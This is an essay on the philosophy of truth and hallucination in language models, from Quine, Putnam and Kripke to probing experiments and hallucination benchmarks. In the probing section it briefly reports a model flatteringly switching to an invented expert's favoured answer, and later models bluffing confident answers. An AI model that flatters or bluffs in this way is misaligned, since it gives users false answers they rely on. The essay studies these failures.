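Davidson's linguist, who hears "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, comes from Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A rabbit's attached parts are present whenever the rabbit is, so the speakers' behaviour doesn't settle whether the word refers to the rabbit or to its parts. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), Quine insists that the example concerns only the *word*, and that the whole utterance has a firm translation, "Lo, a rabbit". Different readings of the words in a sentence can offset one another, leaving the translation of the whole sentence unchanged.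 Quine calls this indeterminacy of reference and regards it as trivial and indisputable.

In Putnam's *permutation argument*, which he published with a general proof in 1981, the changes offset each other exactly. Suppose the world contains only two people, Ada, who sings, and Ben, who doesn't. We can reinterpret the language by swapping what the two names refer to and making "sings" apply to Ben instead of Ada.

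| | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ada" refers to | Ada | Ben |
| "Ben" refers to | Ben | Ada |
| "sings" applies to | Ada only | Ben only |
| "Ada sings" | True | True |
| "Ben sings" | False | False |

On the swapped interpretation "Ada sings" is about Ben, and it is true because "sings" now applies to Ben. The same trick works for any number of objects. Let π be a permutation, that is, a rule that reshuffles the objects without losing or merging any. If a name referred to *x*, let it now refer to π(*x*), and if a predicate applied to the set *P*, let it now apply to π(*P*), the set of things to which π sends the members of *P*. Then

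*x* ∈ *P* if and only if π(*x*) ∈ π(*P*),

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. "Somebody sings" keeps its value as well, since one person sings either way, and so does anything we build from such sentences with "not", "and" or "everybody".

Putnam also defined alternative readings of "cat" and "mat" that leave the truth value of "A cat is on a mat" unchanged in every possible world. On these readings, the words apply to what he calls cats\* and mats\*, which in the actual world are cherries and trees (*Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001).

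Putnam was arguing against the idea that our words have one correct connection to a mind-independent world. David Lewis replied that an interpretation must also respect the right relation of reference, which might be, for example, a causal link between cats and uses of "cat". Putnam answered that a statement of this requirement is just more theory, which we can reinterpret along with the rest. Lewis's side then distinguished between making the *statement* of a requirement true and meeting the requirement. Michael Resnik supported the distinction with Tarski's theorem. A model can meet the condition of making every sentence of a theory true, but if the theory is consistent and includes arithmetic, it can't express that condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers seem to side with Lewis and Resnik, though their reply may not work against newer versions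 of Putnam's argument.

The permutation argument varies what words refer to while holding the truth values of sentences fixed. Even if the argument is sound, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is still false, so a developer who wants a model without falsehoods doesn't need to wait for the debate over it to be settled.

Quine's second, much stronger thesis applies to whole sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* distinguishes his argument "from below", about words, from his argument "from above", about the translation of sentences. Suppose two linguists work independently on an unknown language. Quine thought that their translation manuals could fit all the speakers' behaviour equally well and yet translate the same sentence into English sentences that are not interchangeable. One might be true and the other false.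 Quine held that there would be no fact about which translation was correct, because meaning consists only of what translators can recover from behaviour. He extended the thesis in principle to our own language, since we could translate English into the foreign language with one manual and back with the other.

Quine conceded that he could give no real example, because nobody will translate an unknown language from scratch twice. He discusses an artificial one by Gerald Massey, in which the rival manual in effect translates every sentence as its opposite. To make this fit, the rival translator has to treat the speakers as denying the sentences they volunteer. But someone who denies that it isn't raining is right exactly when someone who asserts that it is raining is right. So a speaker is mistaken in the same cases under both manuals, even though every sentence has opposite translations in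 them.

Quine also expected the indeterminacy to go unnoticed in practice, and thought rival translation manuals would agree most firmly about sentences that report what speakers can plainly see. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that the degree is probably not very high. If Quine is right, some theoretical sentences may lack a settled truth value, but he gives no reason to think the same of sentences about rabbits in front of the speaker.

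Putnam's *Models and Reality* (1980) gives an argument that applies to whole sentences in mathematics. It starts from the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. A *model* of a theory, in the logician's sense, is a collection of objects with an interpretation that makes the theory's sentences true. A set is *countable* if we can pair its members off with whole numbers. The theorem is that any theory in a standard kind of formal language has a countable model if it has any model. This holds even for set theory, which is surprising because set theory has theorems about uncountable sets. It is possible because "uncountable" inside such a model means only that the *model* contains no suitable pairing, although one exists outside it.

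The models considered so far make the same sentences of set theory true, so the differences between them might not trouble a mathematician. Putnam then asks what could single out the intended models. A philosopher who doesn't believe in a mysterious power of grasping sets can appeal only to the axioms people come to accept and the results of observation and measurement. Any axioms people could arrive at will probably leave some sentences of set theory unsettled. A sentence that the axioms leave open will be true in some of the intended models and false in others, and Putnam concludes that it has no determinate truth value.

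Putnam's main example is the axiom "V = L", which means roughly that every set can be built by a certain step-by-step procedure. The logician Kurt Gödel believed it was false. Putnam proves that, for any countable collection of real numbers, set theory with this axiom has a model containing that collection. We could therefore code the correct value of every measurable physical quantity, at every point with rational coordinates in space and time, into a model where "V = L" is true, so no measurement could count against the axiom. Putnam extends this conclusion to the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis. In *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, Button calls this the constructivisation argument and defends Putnam against objections to the mathematics.

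Gödel would have rejected the philosophy, since he thought mathematicians have access to the intended interpretation in some other way. Even if Putnam is right, his argument applies only to sentences that neither axioms nor measurements decide. Putnam builds the correct measurements into his models, so reports of those measurements keep their truth values.

Putnam also argued that a theory that passed every conceivable test could not be false, because some interpretation that meets all our constraints would make it true. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* recounts how he gave up what he called metaphysical realism for a view he called internal realism. Internal realism ties truth more closely to what enquirers could verify. The chatbot's claim that Sydney is Australia's capital would still be false on this view, because an ideal theory would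 contradict it.

### The set of determinate falsehoods

What the zero-error goal needs is much weaker than *v*. Let *F* be the set of pairs (*s*, *c*) such that the sentence *s*, in the context *c*, is false on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Let *O* be the set of pairs in which *s* is something the model asserts and *c* is the context in which it asserts it. The goal is then

*O* ∩ *F* = ∅,

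meaning that nothing the model asserts is determinately false. If every sentence in context were either true or false, this would be the same as requiring that everything the model asserts is true. Where there are gaps, it asks for less.

The definition doesn't require every sentence to have a truth value. The goal has content as long as *F* contains some assertions and leaves out others. "Sydney is the capital of Australia", said today in its ordinary sense, is in *F*, and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is not. Borderline cases elsewhere in the language don't change this, just as a gardener can ask visitors to stay off the flower beds even if nobody has decided whether the strip of daisies by the path is a flower bed.

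For vague words, *supervaluation* defines "every acceptable way". Kit Fine gave the best-known version in 1975. We sharpen "heap" by picking a cut-off and counting every pile with at least that many grains as a heap. A sharpening is acceptable if it agrees with our judgments in the clear cases. Suppose the acceptable cut-offs run from 20 grains to 200. Then "three grains make a heap" is false on every acceptable sharpening and belongs to *F*. "A thousand grains make a heap" is true on every acceptable sharpening. "Fifty grains make a heap" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither determinately true nor determinately false.

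Supervaluation has the odd consequence that "there is a sharp cut-off for heaps" is true, although no particular number of grains is determinately the cut-off. This is because every sharpening has a last number of grains that fails to make a heap. Critics think this gives up the idea the theory was meant to protect, that "heap" has no sharp boundary. The objection is serious for a theory of vagueness, but it doesn't affect the verdict on three grains.

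Saul Kripke, an American logician, did something similar for the word "true" in 1975. His construction starts with a language in which nobody has yet settled which sentences "true" applies to. Sentences without the word get their values from the world, so "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true and the sentence about Sydney is false. At the next stage, "true" applies to the first sentence but not to the second. This gives a value to "'Canberra is the capital of Australia' is true", and a sentence about that sentence gets its value at the following stage. Once a sentence has a value, it keeps it at every later stage. Kripke proved that if we continue through infinitely many stages and beyond, we reach a point after which nothing changes.

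At that point a sentence and the statement that it is true always have the same status, so the language contains its own truth predicate. But some sentences never get a value. The liar is one, because it could get a value only after it already had one. "This sentence is true" is another, because nothing determines whether it is true or false, although it isn't paradoxical. Tarski's contradiction doesn't arise, because deriving it requires every sentence to be true or false.

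Whether a sentence gets a value can also depend on ordinary facts. Suppose a chatbot says "The last sentence on that web page is false", and the last sentence on the page is "What the chatbot says about this page is true". Neither can consistently be true or false. If the page had ended with an ordinary sentence, the chatbot's remark would have been ordinary too. *F* needs no special rule for this, since it contains pairs of sentences and contexts. On Kripke's account, the remark is in *F* for some pages and not for others, and for this page it has no value.

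This goal may be too easy to meet. A model could assert many borderline sentences and still stay outside *F*. If Strawson is right, it could also make claims about Kalai's Harvard dissertation, which doesn't exist, without stating a falsehood. Developers can fix the second problem by counting what a model presupposes among the things it asserts, since "Kalai wrote a dissertation at Harvard" is in *F* on any theory. To rule out borderline assertions too, they can require that everything the model asserts be determinately true. This stricter aim doesn't require every sentence to have a truth value either.

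Premise 2 is therefore false. To restore the objection, someone would have to show that *F* is empty, meaning that nothing anyone says is determinately false. The heap, missing-king and liar examples each remove only some sentences from *F*. Quine's thesis about whole sentences would empty *F* only if it applied even to sentences about capitals and birthdays, and if each mistaken sentence were true under some acceptable translation.

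### A set with a blurred edge

A more technical objection to *F* is that the word "acceptable" in its definition is itself vague. If 20 grains is an acceptable cut-off for heaps, it is hard to see why 19 isn't, and repeating that step leads back to a single grain. It may be unclear whether "Nineteen grains make a heap" is determinately false or only borderline. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*. It means that no fact settles exactly which pairs belong to *F*, so a mathematician could fairly object that *F* is not yet a set.

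The complaint is strictly correct, because we get a set only after choosing which sharpenings to accept, and several choices are reasonable. But a speaker can stay clear of the boundary without knowing exactly where it is. Suppose reasonable people put the lowest acceptable cut-off for a heap anywhere between 15 and 30 grains. A model that calls something a heap only if it has at least 50 grains will not call something a heap when that is determinately false, whichever choice they make.

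The objector can raise the same problem again, because "reasonable" is vague too. There may be no sharp line between reasonable and unreasonable choices, at this level or any higher one. But the margin requires only some clear cases. Even the heap paradox depends on clear cases at both ends, because it starts from the facts that ten thousand grains make a heap and one grain doesn't.

How much a model loses by keeping a margin depends on how strict the aim is. If the model only has to stay outside *F*, it loses very little by not calling 40 grains a heap, since that sentence was borderline anyway. If it has to assert only determinate truths, the margin lies on the other side of the borderline region. With acceptable cut-offs that run up to about 200 grains, a cautious model might not call anything under 300 grains a heap, which would rule out about a hundred true assertions. A wider margin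 makes the model safer against disputes over the edge but rules out more true assertions.

Leaving borderline cases unanswered matters more for real questions than for questions about heaps of sand. Suppose a tenant's contract says that the landlord must make repairs within a "reasonable time", and the tenant asks whether six weeks is too long to wait for a new boiler. A model with a wide margin would say only that six hours is reasonable and two years isn't, which doesn't help the tenant. It could be more useful by saying how long the tenant has waited and how long courts have allowed in comparable cases, just as a weather service can report 22 degrees without deciding whether the day is warm. But these facts don't always settle whether six weeks is too long, which is what the tenant asked.

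### Reporting a gap

A model can still give a useful answer when a sentence lacks a truth value, or may lack one. A clear example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) can't disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it, assuming in both cases that the axioms are consistent. If a user asks whether the hypothesis is true, a plain yes or no is risky. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki and colleagues give an acceptable answer: "It can be neither proved nor disproved under ZFC."

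This answer is true, and the model can give it without deciding whether the hypothesis has a truth value. On Putnam's view it has none, while someone who shares Gödel's realism thinks it has one that the axioms don't settle. Both accept the results of Gödel and Cohen. Saying "The continuum hypothesis is neither true nor false" would be much riskier, because the model would be siding with Putnam, and a sentence can be true even if it can't be proved from a given set of axioms.

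The same approach works for most of the other hard cases. A model can say that fifty grains is a borderline case of a heap, that France has no king, or that the International Astronomical Union has not counted Pluto as a planet since 2006. The term "borderline" is itself vague, so reports of borderline cases need a margin too, but fifty grains is clearly borderline if the disputed cut-offs run from about 20 to 200.

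The liar is the exception, because saying that it has no truth value can seem to lead to a contradiction. Take the variant "This sentence is not true". If a model says that the sentence has no truth value, it seems to follow that the sentence is not true. But that is what the sentence states, so it seems to be true after all. Kripke acknowledged that his construction doesn't remove this difficulty. Sentences in the language he built can't express the fact that its own liar sentences are not true, so he had to say so in a richer language that describes the first. A model that answers in English has no such richer language to move to, but it can still truthfully say that philosophers disagree about whether the sentence has a truth value.

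## Can a language model's output be true or false at all?

The set *F* of determinate falsehoods consists of sentences paired with contexts, on the assumption that each sentence means something in its context. Some philosophers deny that sentences from language models do. If text that a program generates from patterns in other text has no meaning, then nothing a chatbot produces is false, and the word "hallucination" refers to nothing. Every existing model would then trivially meet the goal of zero errors.

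### Meaning without a speaker

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions.

They support the first premise with a story about a speaker called Sita. She sees something caught in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they naturally take her to mean that kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat the sentence was about, although her listeners had good reason to understand it the other way.

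The premise is meant to cover all words, even unambiguous ones, because marks on a screen could belong to any number of possible languages, and a speaker's intentions determine which one. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. These intentions needn't be conscious. Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal that is linked to the word "bat", and to speak because of a thought containing that concept.

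Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how models process text. A model's software first cuts the text into tokens, which often aren't units of meaning, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector for "bat" is the same whether the text is about the animal or the baseball bat. Nothing in the model indicates that its vectors stand for words, since the same kind of program can learn from proteins or brain scans.

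The point about "bat" holds only for the first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a model starts with one vector per token and then updates each vector, layer by layer, with information from the preceding text. After a few layers, "bat" in an answer about flying mammals can have a different vector from "bat" in an answer about cricket. This removes one reason for thinking that the model can't intend anything, though it doesn't prove that it does.

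Other critics say that the producer of a sentence needs no special intention, because the words already have a history of use. In an example from Mandelkern and Linzen, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Peano until an unreliable web page tells her that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she is talking about Peano, because the name already referred to him in the community she got it from, and what she says is false, because Gödel proved it. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can pick up the name in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to go on using it as others do. In an example from Kripke, someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark doesn't have that intention.

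They accept that people learn things from chatbots. In their view, readers treat the output as if a competent speaker had written it, much as a walker might read words into a trail that an ant happened to leave in the sand. They call the meaning that readers supply *ersatz meaning*. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot replies that a bat can, a sensible reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because that reading fits the question and is more likely to teach the reader something.

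The goal of zero errors requires only ersatz meaning. Once readers settle on an interpretation of a sentence, the sentence is true or false on that interpretation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe hallucinations as sentences that are "false, on their most natural interpretation". A developer who accepts their whole argument can still aim for a model whose outputs are never false in this sense, and would test it exactly as before.

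### What readers take the words to mean

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, rejects the first premise. If someone scribbles "It's raining" with no thought of telling anybody, a passer-by who finds the note can still treat it as information about the weather and act on it. Maps and diagrams have no intentions either, and Leighton traces their content to how people use, correct and rely on them. On this view, model outputs get their content in the same way. A model can adjust its text when someone corrects it, although nobody can hold it responsible for a claim as they would a person.

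Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a person drew the map and meant something by it. This answer works less well for mistakes that no person made. Suppose a software fault makes a railway's departure board show platform 4 for a train that leaves from platform 5. Nobody intended to say that the train leaves from platform 4, but the board is still wrong, and passengers who believe it miss their train.

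The board also suggests how to treat Sita's bat. Her intention mattered because it conflicted with the reading her listeners found natural. If a model has no intentions, there is no intention to conflict with the public meaning of its words.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a further argument that meaning makes no difference to a model. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. This seems right, but the outputs would differ in truth value because readers there would understand them differently. Whether a sentence is false depends on what it means in the community that uses it, which the weights alone don't determine.

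Public meaning can be ambiguous, so a developer has to decide which readings count. Floridi and colleagues take a strict line. They let one output express several propositions, and call the output sound only if a well-informed person could draw every one of them from reliable content. Prompts can be ambiguous too. Let *P*(*h*) be the set of propositions that such a person could draw in the user's situation *h*, and let *p*(*h*) be the prompt that the user types. The answers to a prompt *c* that are safe whoever typed it are

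⋂ {*P*(*h*) : *p*(*h*) = *c*},

that is, the propositions that belong to *P*(*h*) for every situation that could have led to the prompt. If a user asks what a bat weighs, a model can say that a small bat of the flying kind weighs a few grams and a baseball bat about a kilogram.

### If language only predicts itself

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that people's words have a meaning that models' words lack. Barenholtz makes the broader claim that language doesn't map reality, even when people use it. He compares the internet to clay tablets in a lost script. If someone discovered how to predict the right side of each tablet from the left, we would still want to know what the signs mean. A language model stores "red" as a position relative to "orange", "blood", "firetruck" and every other word, with no information about what red looks like, and learns to talk from such relations. Barenholtz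 thinks this is also the best explanation of human language. On this account, words get their meaning from helping to produce more words, mental images and, eventually, coordinated action.

Language models show that a system can produce fluent language without contact with the world, but that doesn't show that language isn't about the world. A program could learn to continue a tide table from earlier figures, with no data about the sea or the moon. The new figures would still be about the tide, and a skipper who relied on a wrong one could run aground. The program can find a pattern in the table only because the sea's movements produced it.

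Floridi and colleagues say something similar about the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how symbols become connected to things. In their view, models get round the problem rather than solve it, by using text written by people who had already connected words to things through their own experience. Barenholtz's account also allows for mistakes, because coordinated action can fail. For example, people will go to the wrong room if a chatbot says that a meeting is in room 12 when it is in room 21.

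Another charge is that models produce *bullshit* in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what they say is true. In *Language Without Propositions*, the philosopher Mácha accepts only part of the comparison. Training rewards plausible text, so a model is as indifferent to truth as a bullshitter. But bullshitters understand the norm of truth and could start to respect it, while a model, according to Mácha, has no concept of truth.

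Neither version of the charge implies that the outputs lack truth values. A salesman who says a car has had one owner, without caring whether it has, may be right by luck, but if the car has had three owners, what he said is false. Anyone who objects to models because they don't care about truth is assuming that their outputs can be true or false.

### Mácha's two problems

Mácha distinguishes two obstacles to true output. The *truth source problem* is that nothing in a model's training text or prompts reliably marks which sentences are true. For example, the myth that people use only 10% of their brains appears in text more often than its correction. The *truth representation problem* is that a model represents tokens, not propositions, so it contains nothing that could be true in Mácha's sense of corresponding to the facts.

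Solving one problem would not solve the other, because a model trained only on true sentences could still recombine their parts into a false one, and a perfect way of storing truths would be useless without any truths to store. Mácha blames the lack of internal propositions for the most typical hallucinations, in which a model confidently states something that appears nowhere in its training text, as the chatbots did with Adam Kalai's dissertation.

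Mácha takes a proposition inside a model to be a separate unit with a truth value (or a probability of truth) and a link to some checkable state of affairs. Engineers should also be able to find and change it without disturbing the rest of the model. Mácha cites an editing experiment by De Cao and colleagues that suggests current models don't store facts this way. When they edited a model to answer "Windhoek" instead of "Namibia" for the capital of Namibia, it also became less likely to answer "Moscow" for the capital of Russia.

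The philosopher David Chalmers is more hopeful about current models. He wants to explain AI systems by the propositions they represent and their attitudes to those propositions, which he thinks the middle layers of a network may hold. He would identify them by adapting the method of Davidson's linguist, who works out an unknown language from what its speakers say, but would also use facts about the system's internal states. Mácha objects that the linguist has to assume that speakers are mostly right, and that models hallucinate too much for that assumption to hold. Chalmers answers that people also give many wrong answers, and that models are consistently right on many subjects. Mácha replies that people make mistakes within a system of beliefs that they can justify, while a model produces true and false sentences by the same statistical process.

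This objection starts from the claim that a model's outputs are full of falsehoods. On Davidson's view, if nobody can interpret a speaker, there is no reason to think the speaker is saying anything, true or false, so the claim requires that someone has already interpreted the outputs. Mácha can interpret them as ordinary English, but then they are true or false whether or not the model has beliefs.

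As a remedy, Mácha proposes giving each of a large stock of basic propositions a nearly separate direction in the model's lowest layer, so that engineers could correct one without changing the others. The idea revives *logical atomism*, a programme of Bertrand Russell and the early Wittgenstein, who hoped to analyse language into basic propositions. Wittgenstein required these to be independent of one another. Mácha presents the remedy as a research programme and admits that it would need far more units than the 50,000 or so tokens that models handle now.

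Wittgenstein gave up the idea partly because simple propositions can exclude one another. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" can't both be true, yet a model that stored them independently could mark both as true. Mácha treats independence as an ideal for engineers to approximate and leaves such connections to a higher level of the system. That level would be largely responsible for keeping the model's claims consistent.

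### Looking for truth inside models

Researchers can check whether anything inside a model tracks the difference between true and false. They record the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text, and train a small classifier called a *probe* to predict some fact from them. In one experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, a model was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could then predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the experimenters altered the activations to fit a different board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly, so the model had been using this information to predict moves.

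Goldstein and Levinstein consider five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation, including that a system's internal states carry information about the world, affect its behaviour and mirror the structure of what they represent. They conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

Researchers look for truth in particular by training a probe on sentences labelled true or false and testing it on new ones. They usually report AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe gets every pair backwards.

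In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried four kinds of probe on statements about classes of animals. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, all four scored 1.0. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.58. The probes were therefore detecting something the model had learned in training.

A probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect which words go together. Negation is a useful test, because "Paris is not in Australia" is true although Paris and Australia don't belong together. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. If any score above 0.5 counts as success, the probes succeeded on none of the topics with the older Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B, and all six with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

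The result also depends on which layer researchers probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) studied a 32-layer version of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0. They had probably learned whether the city and the country match, which gives the wrong answer when a sentence contains "not". Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence.

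Probes did worse on counting, which Poulis and colleagues tested with sentences of the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Probes trained on these sentences scored 0.82 on them, while probes trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three. The longer sentences may have been part of the problem, and the largest model tested had only nine billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

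Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on a model with 70 billion parameters, using sentences about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes scored above 0.95 on the subject they were trained on and did well on the other four. To test flattery, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again on behalf of an invented expert who favoured a particular answer. The probes scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model switched to the expert's answer. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so the model does contain a shared signal, but finding it required training on examples of flattery.

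The good results on fiction raise doubt about what the probes detect. The researchers counted "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, although Frodo never existed. If a probe classifies this sentence the same way as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level", it may be detecting whether a sentence agrees with the relevant texts rather than with the world.

Apart from the flattery cases, the sentences in these experiments came from researchers, but hallucinations occur in a model's own answers. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, sampled 32 answers to each of more than 20,000 trivia questions from three small models. A probe might rely on right answers tending to be shorter, for example. To prevent this, the researchers added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was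 correct. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers with each word, so neither the answer's length nor the added word could help on its own.

The probes scored 0.69 to 0.76 on new questions from the same collection. Without further training, they scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second collection and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which asks about obscure subjects. All these scores are better than chance, but 0.57 is too low to be much use for catching errors. If right answers tend to be shorter, the design also still lets a probe exploit answer length by learning to accept "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones.

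Critics doubt that there is a single truth signal for all these probes to find. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks have little in common, and concludes that models have several unrelated "geometries of truth". Ying and colleagues reply that failing to find a shared signal doesn't show that there is none, and their combined probe supports this reply. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points to sentences that are neither true nor false. Probes with only two categories often confidently classify these sentences as true or false, which suggests that the probes detect something that only correlates with truth.

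A signal can also be present without guiding what the model writes. Ying and colleagues adjusted a smaller model's activations as it handled 1,024 factual questions. Most adjustments based on signals specific to one subject slightly favoured the right answers, but an adjustment based on the general signal slightly favoured the wrong ones.

The evidence makes it hard to claim that truth plays no part in what happens inside a model. But none of these experiments found propositions in Mácha's demanding sense, which requires units that engineers can change one at a time.

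### Does a model have to represent truth?

Mácha holds that a model can't avoid falsehoods unless it represents truth internally. A pocket calculator is a counterexample, because its circuits produce the right digits without anything inside it marking "7 × 8 = 56" as true. Its makers can still aim for a machine that never shows a wrong product of two small whole numbers, and they know what would count as a failure.

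Mácha could reply that a calculator follows rules that guarantee the correct result, and that nobody has such rules for birthdays or dissertation titles. A model that generates text on any subject may need an internal record of what is true to avoid falsehoods in practice. But this is a claim about how to avoid falsehoods, and it makes sense only if that aim is meaningful.

Engineers could also keep the record outside the model. For example, a second program could let through only the model's sentences that match an entry in a list of capital cities that people have checked. As long as the list is correct, the two programs together will never name the wrong capital. Neither program needs a concept of truth, though the people who check the list need to know what would make an entry false.

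## What are answers checked against, and who chooses it?

A program that lets through only sentences on a checked list of capital cities can be no more accurate than the list, and somebody has to choose the list. An evaluator testing for hallucination also has to choose what to check a model's answers against, such as a document, a database or an answer key, and the same answer can pass against one and fail against another. A critic could conclude that "hallucination" means only disagreement with whatever the evaluator chose.

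### What goes into a verdict

Liu and colleagues agree that every verdict depends on such choices, and they want evaluators to state them. Suppose a model receives an input *x* and produces an output *y*. To decide whether *y* hallucinates, an evaluator has to specify five things:

- The *reference world*, *W*, fixes what counts as true for the task. It consists of possible states of the world, possible histories (such as earlier instructions or moves) and rules about which of these can go together. A document, a database or a running program can serve as *W*.
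- The *view function*, *V*, picks out the part of *W* that the model can see when it answers.
- The *conflict policy*, *P*, determines which source prevails when sources disagree.
- *Claim extraction* breaks the output into a set of separate claims, *C*(*y*).
- The *truth function*, *T*, labels each claim *c* true, false or unknown, given the input, the reference world and the conflict policy.

The output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false:

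*T*(*x*, *c*) = false for some *c* in *C*(*y*).

A model can hallucinate about things it can't see. For example, if a model without access to the Nobel records says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the claim is false because the records list Jon Fosse. An ordinary answer key is a simple case of the framework, in which the truth function looks up a stored answer. Such a key can't handle claims whose truth changes during a task. In a text-based game, for example, whether the player can see an object may depend on whether they have picked up a lamp.

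The table shows how much the choice of *W* matters for the model that was told Sherlock Holmes's address and replied that he has no real one.

| Claim | *W* is the passage, which overrides outside knowledge | *W* is the actual world |
|---|---|---|
| "Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" | True | False |
| "Holmes has no real address" | False | True |
| "According to the passage, Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" | True | True |

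The labels on the first two claims switch, which is no more mysterious than "I live in Oslo" being true when one person says it and false when another does. The claim that begins "According to the passage" is about the passage whichever *W* is chosen, so its label stays the same.

Liu and colleagues also work through an example in which a model summarizes a news article about an invented company, TechCorp. In the article, TechCorp's third-quarter revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. Its chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply problems in Southeast Asia, and the shares fell 8%. In the model's summary, TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and Smith praised its strong performance despite supply problems. The article is the reference world, and the rules treat it as complete and authoritative.

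The claim that revenue was $2.1 billion is true. The claim that TechCorp exceeded expectations is false, because 2.1 is less than 2.3. Liu and colleagues also label as false the claim that Smith praised the company's performance, since in the article she is explaining a shortfall. But a chief executive can explain a shortfall and still praise the company. If the article might have left out some of her remarks, the right label would be "unknown", so the label "false" depends on the rule that the article is complete. The summary also omits the fall in the share price, but this doesn't count against it because the framework covers only the claims an output makes.

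This definition doesn't count an "unknown" claim as a hallucination, so it can miss the unsupported additions that older definitions were meant to catch. In van Deemter's example of the Italian restaurant, "veggie" would be unknown unless the evaluator adds a rule that the input is complete. Liu and colleagues give another example, in which a model invents a capital and a population for Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film. They label the capital false and the population unknown, although the invented population could mislead a reader just as badly. Russell's treatment of the king of France would make both claims false.

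Claim extraction also has to preserve hedges. "The shop is open" and "The shop is probably open" are different claims, and an evaluator who treats them alike will penalise honest hedging.

At one point Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" more narrowly, for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world. This would exclude bluffs that a model makes because its training rewarded confident answers even when it was unsure. Their formal definition makes no such exception, and neither does the goal of zero errors, since a false bluff is still an error.

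### Worlds where a program knows every fact

In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) apply the framework in three kinds of test. They built 33 levels of a *gridworld*, a simple game in which a character moves between squares among doors, fires and floods, and wrote 839 questions about it. For chess, they took positions from real puzzles and played random legal moves, 14 by default, so that a model couldn't rely on positions it had seen in training. A chess program then computed the answers to 350 questions. The remaining 529 questions are about records of an AI agent carrying out 110 software tasks by typing commands on a Linux computer.

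These tests include deliberate conflicts between sources. Some gridworld levels contain signs that contradict what the character can see, and the conflict policy is to trust direct observation. Some chess questions give the model the board along with a one-line description of it in which two pieces are swapped.

The table gives the share of questions that each of five of the models got wrong. For chess, it uses the results without the misleading description. "Thinking" means the model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

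| Model | Gridworld | Chess | Linux records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (thinking) | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| o3 (thinking) | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.1% | 62.9% | 51.8% |

The comparison favours the thinking models, which could use about 16,000 tokens to reason, while the others had 256 tokens for their whole answer. Without thinking, GPT-5.5 got 48.3% of the chess questions wrong.

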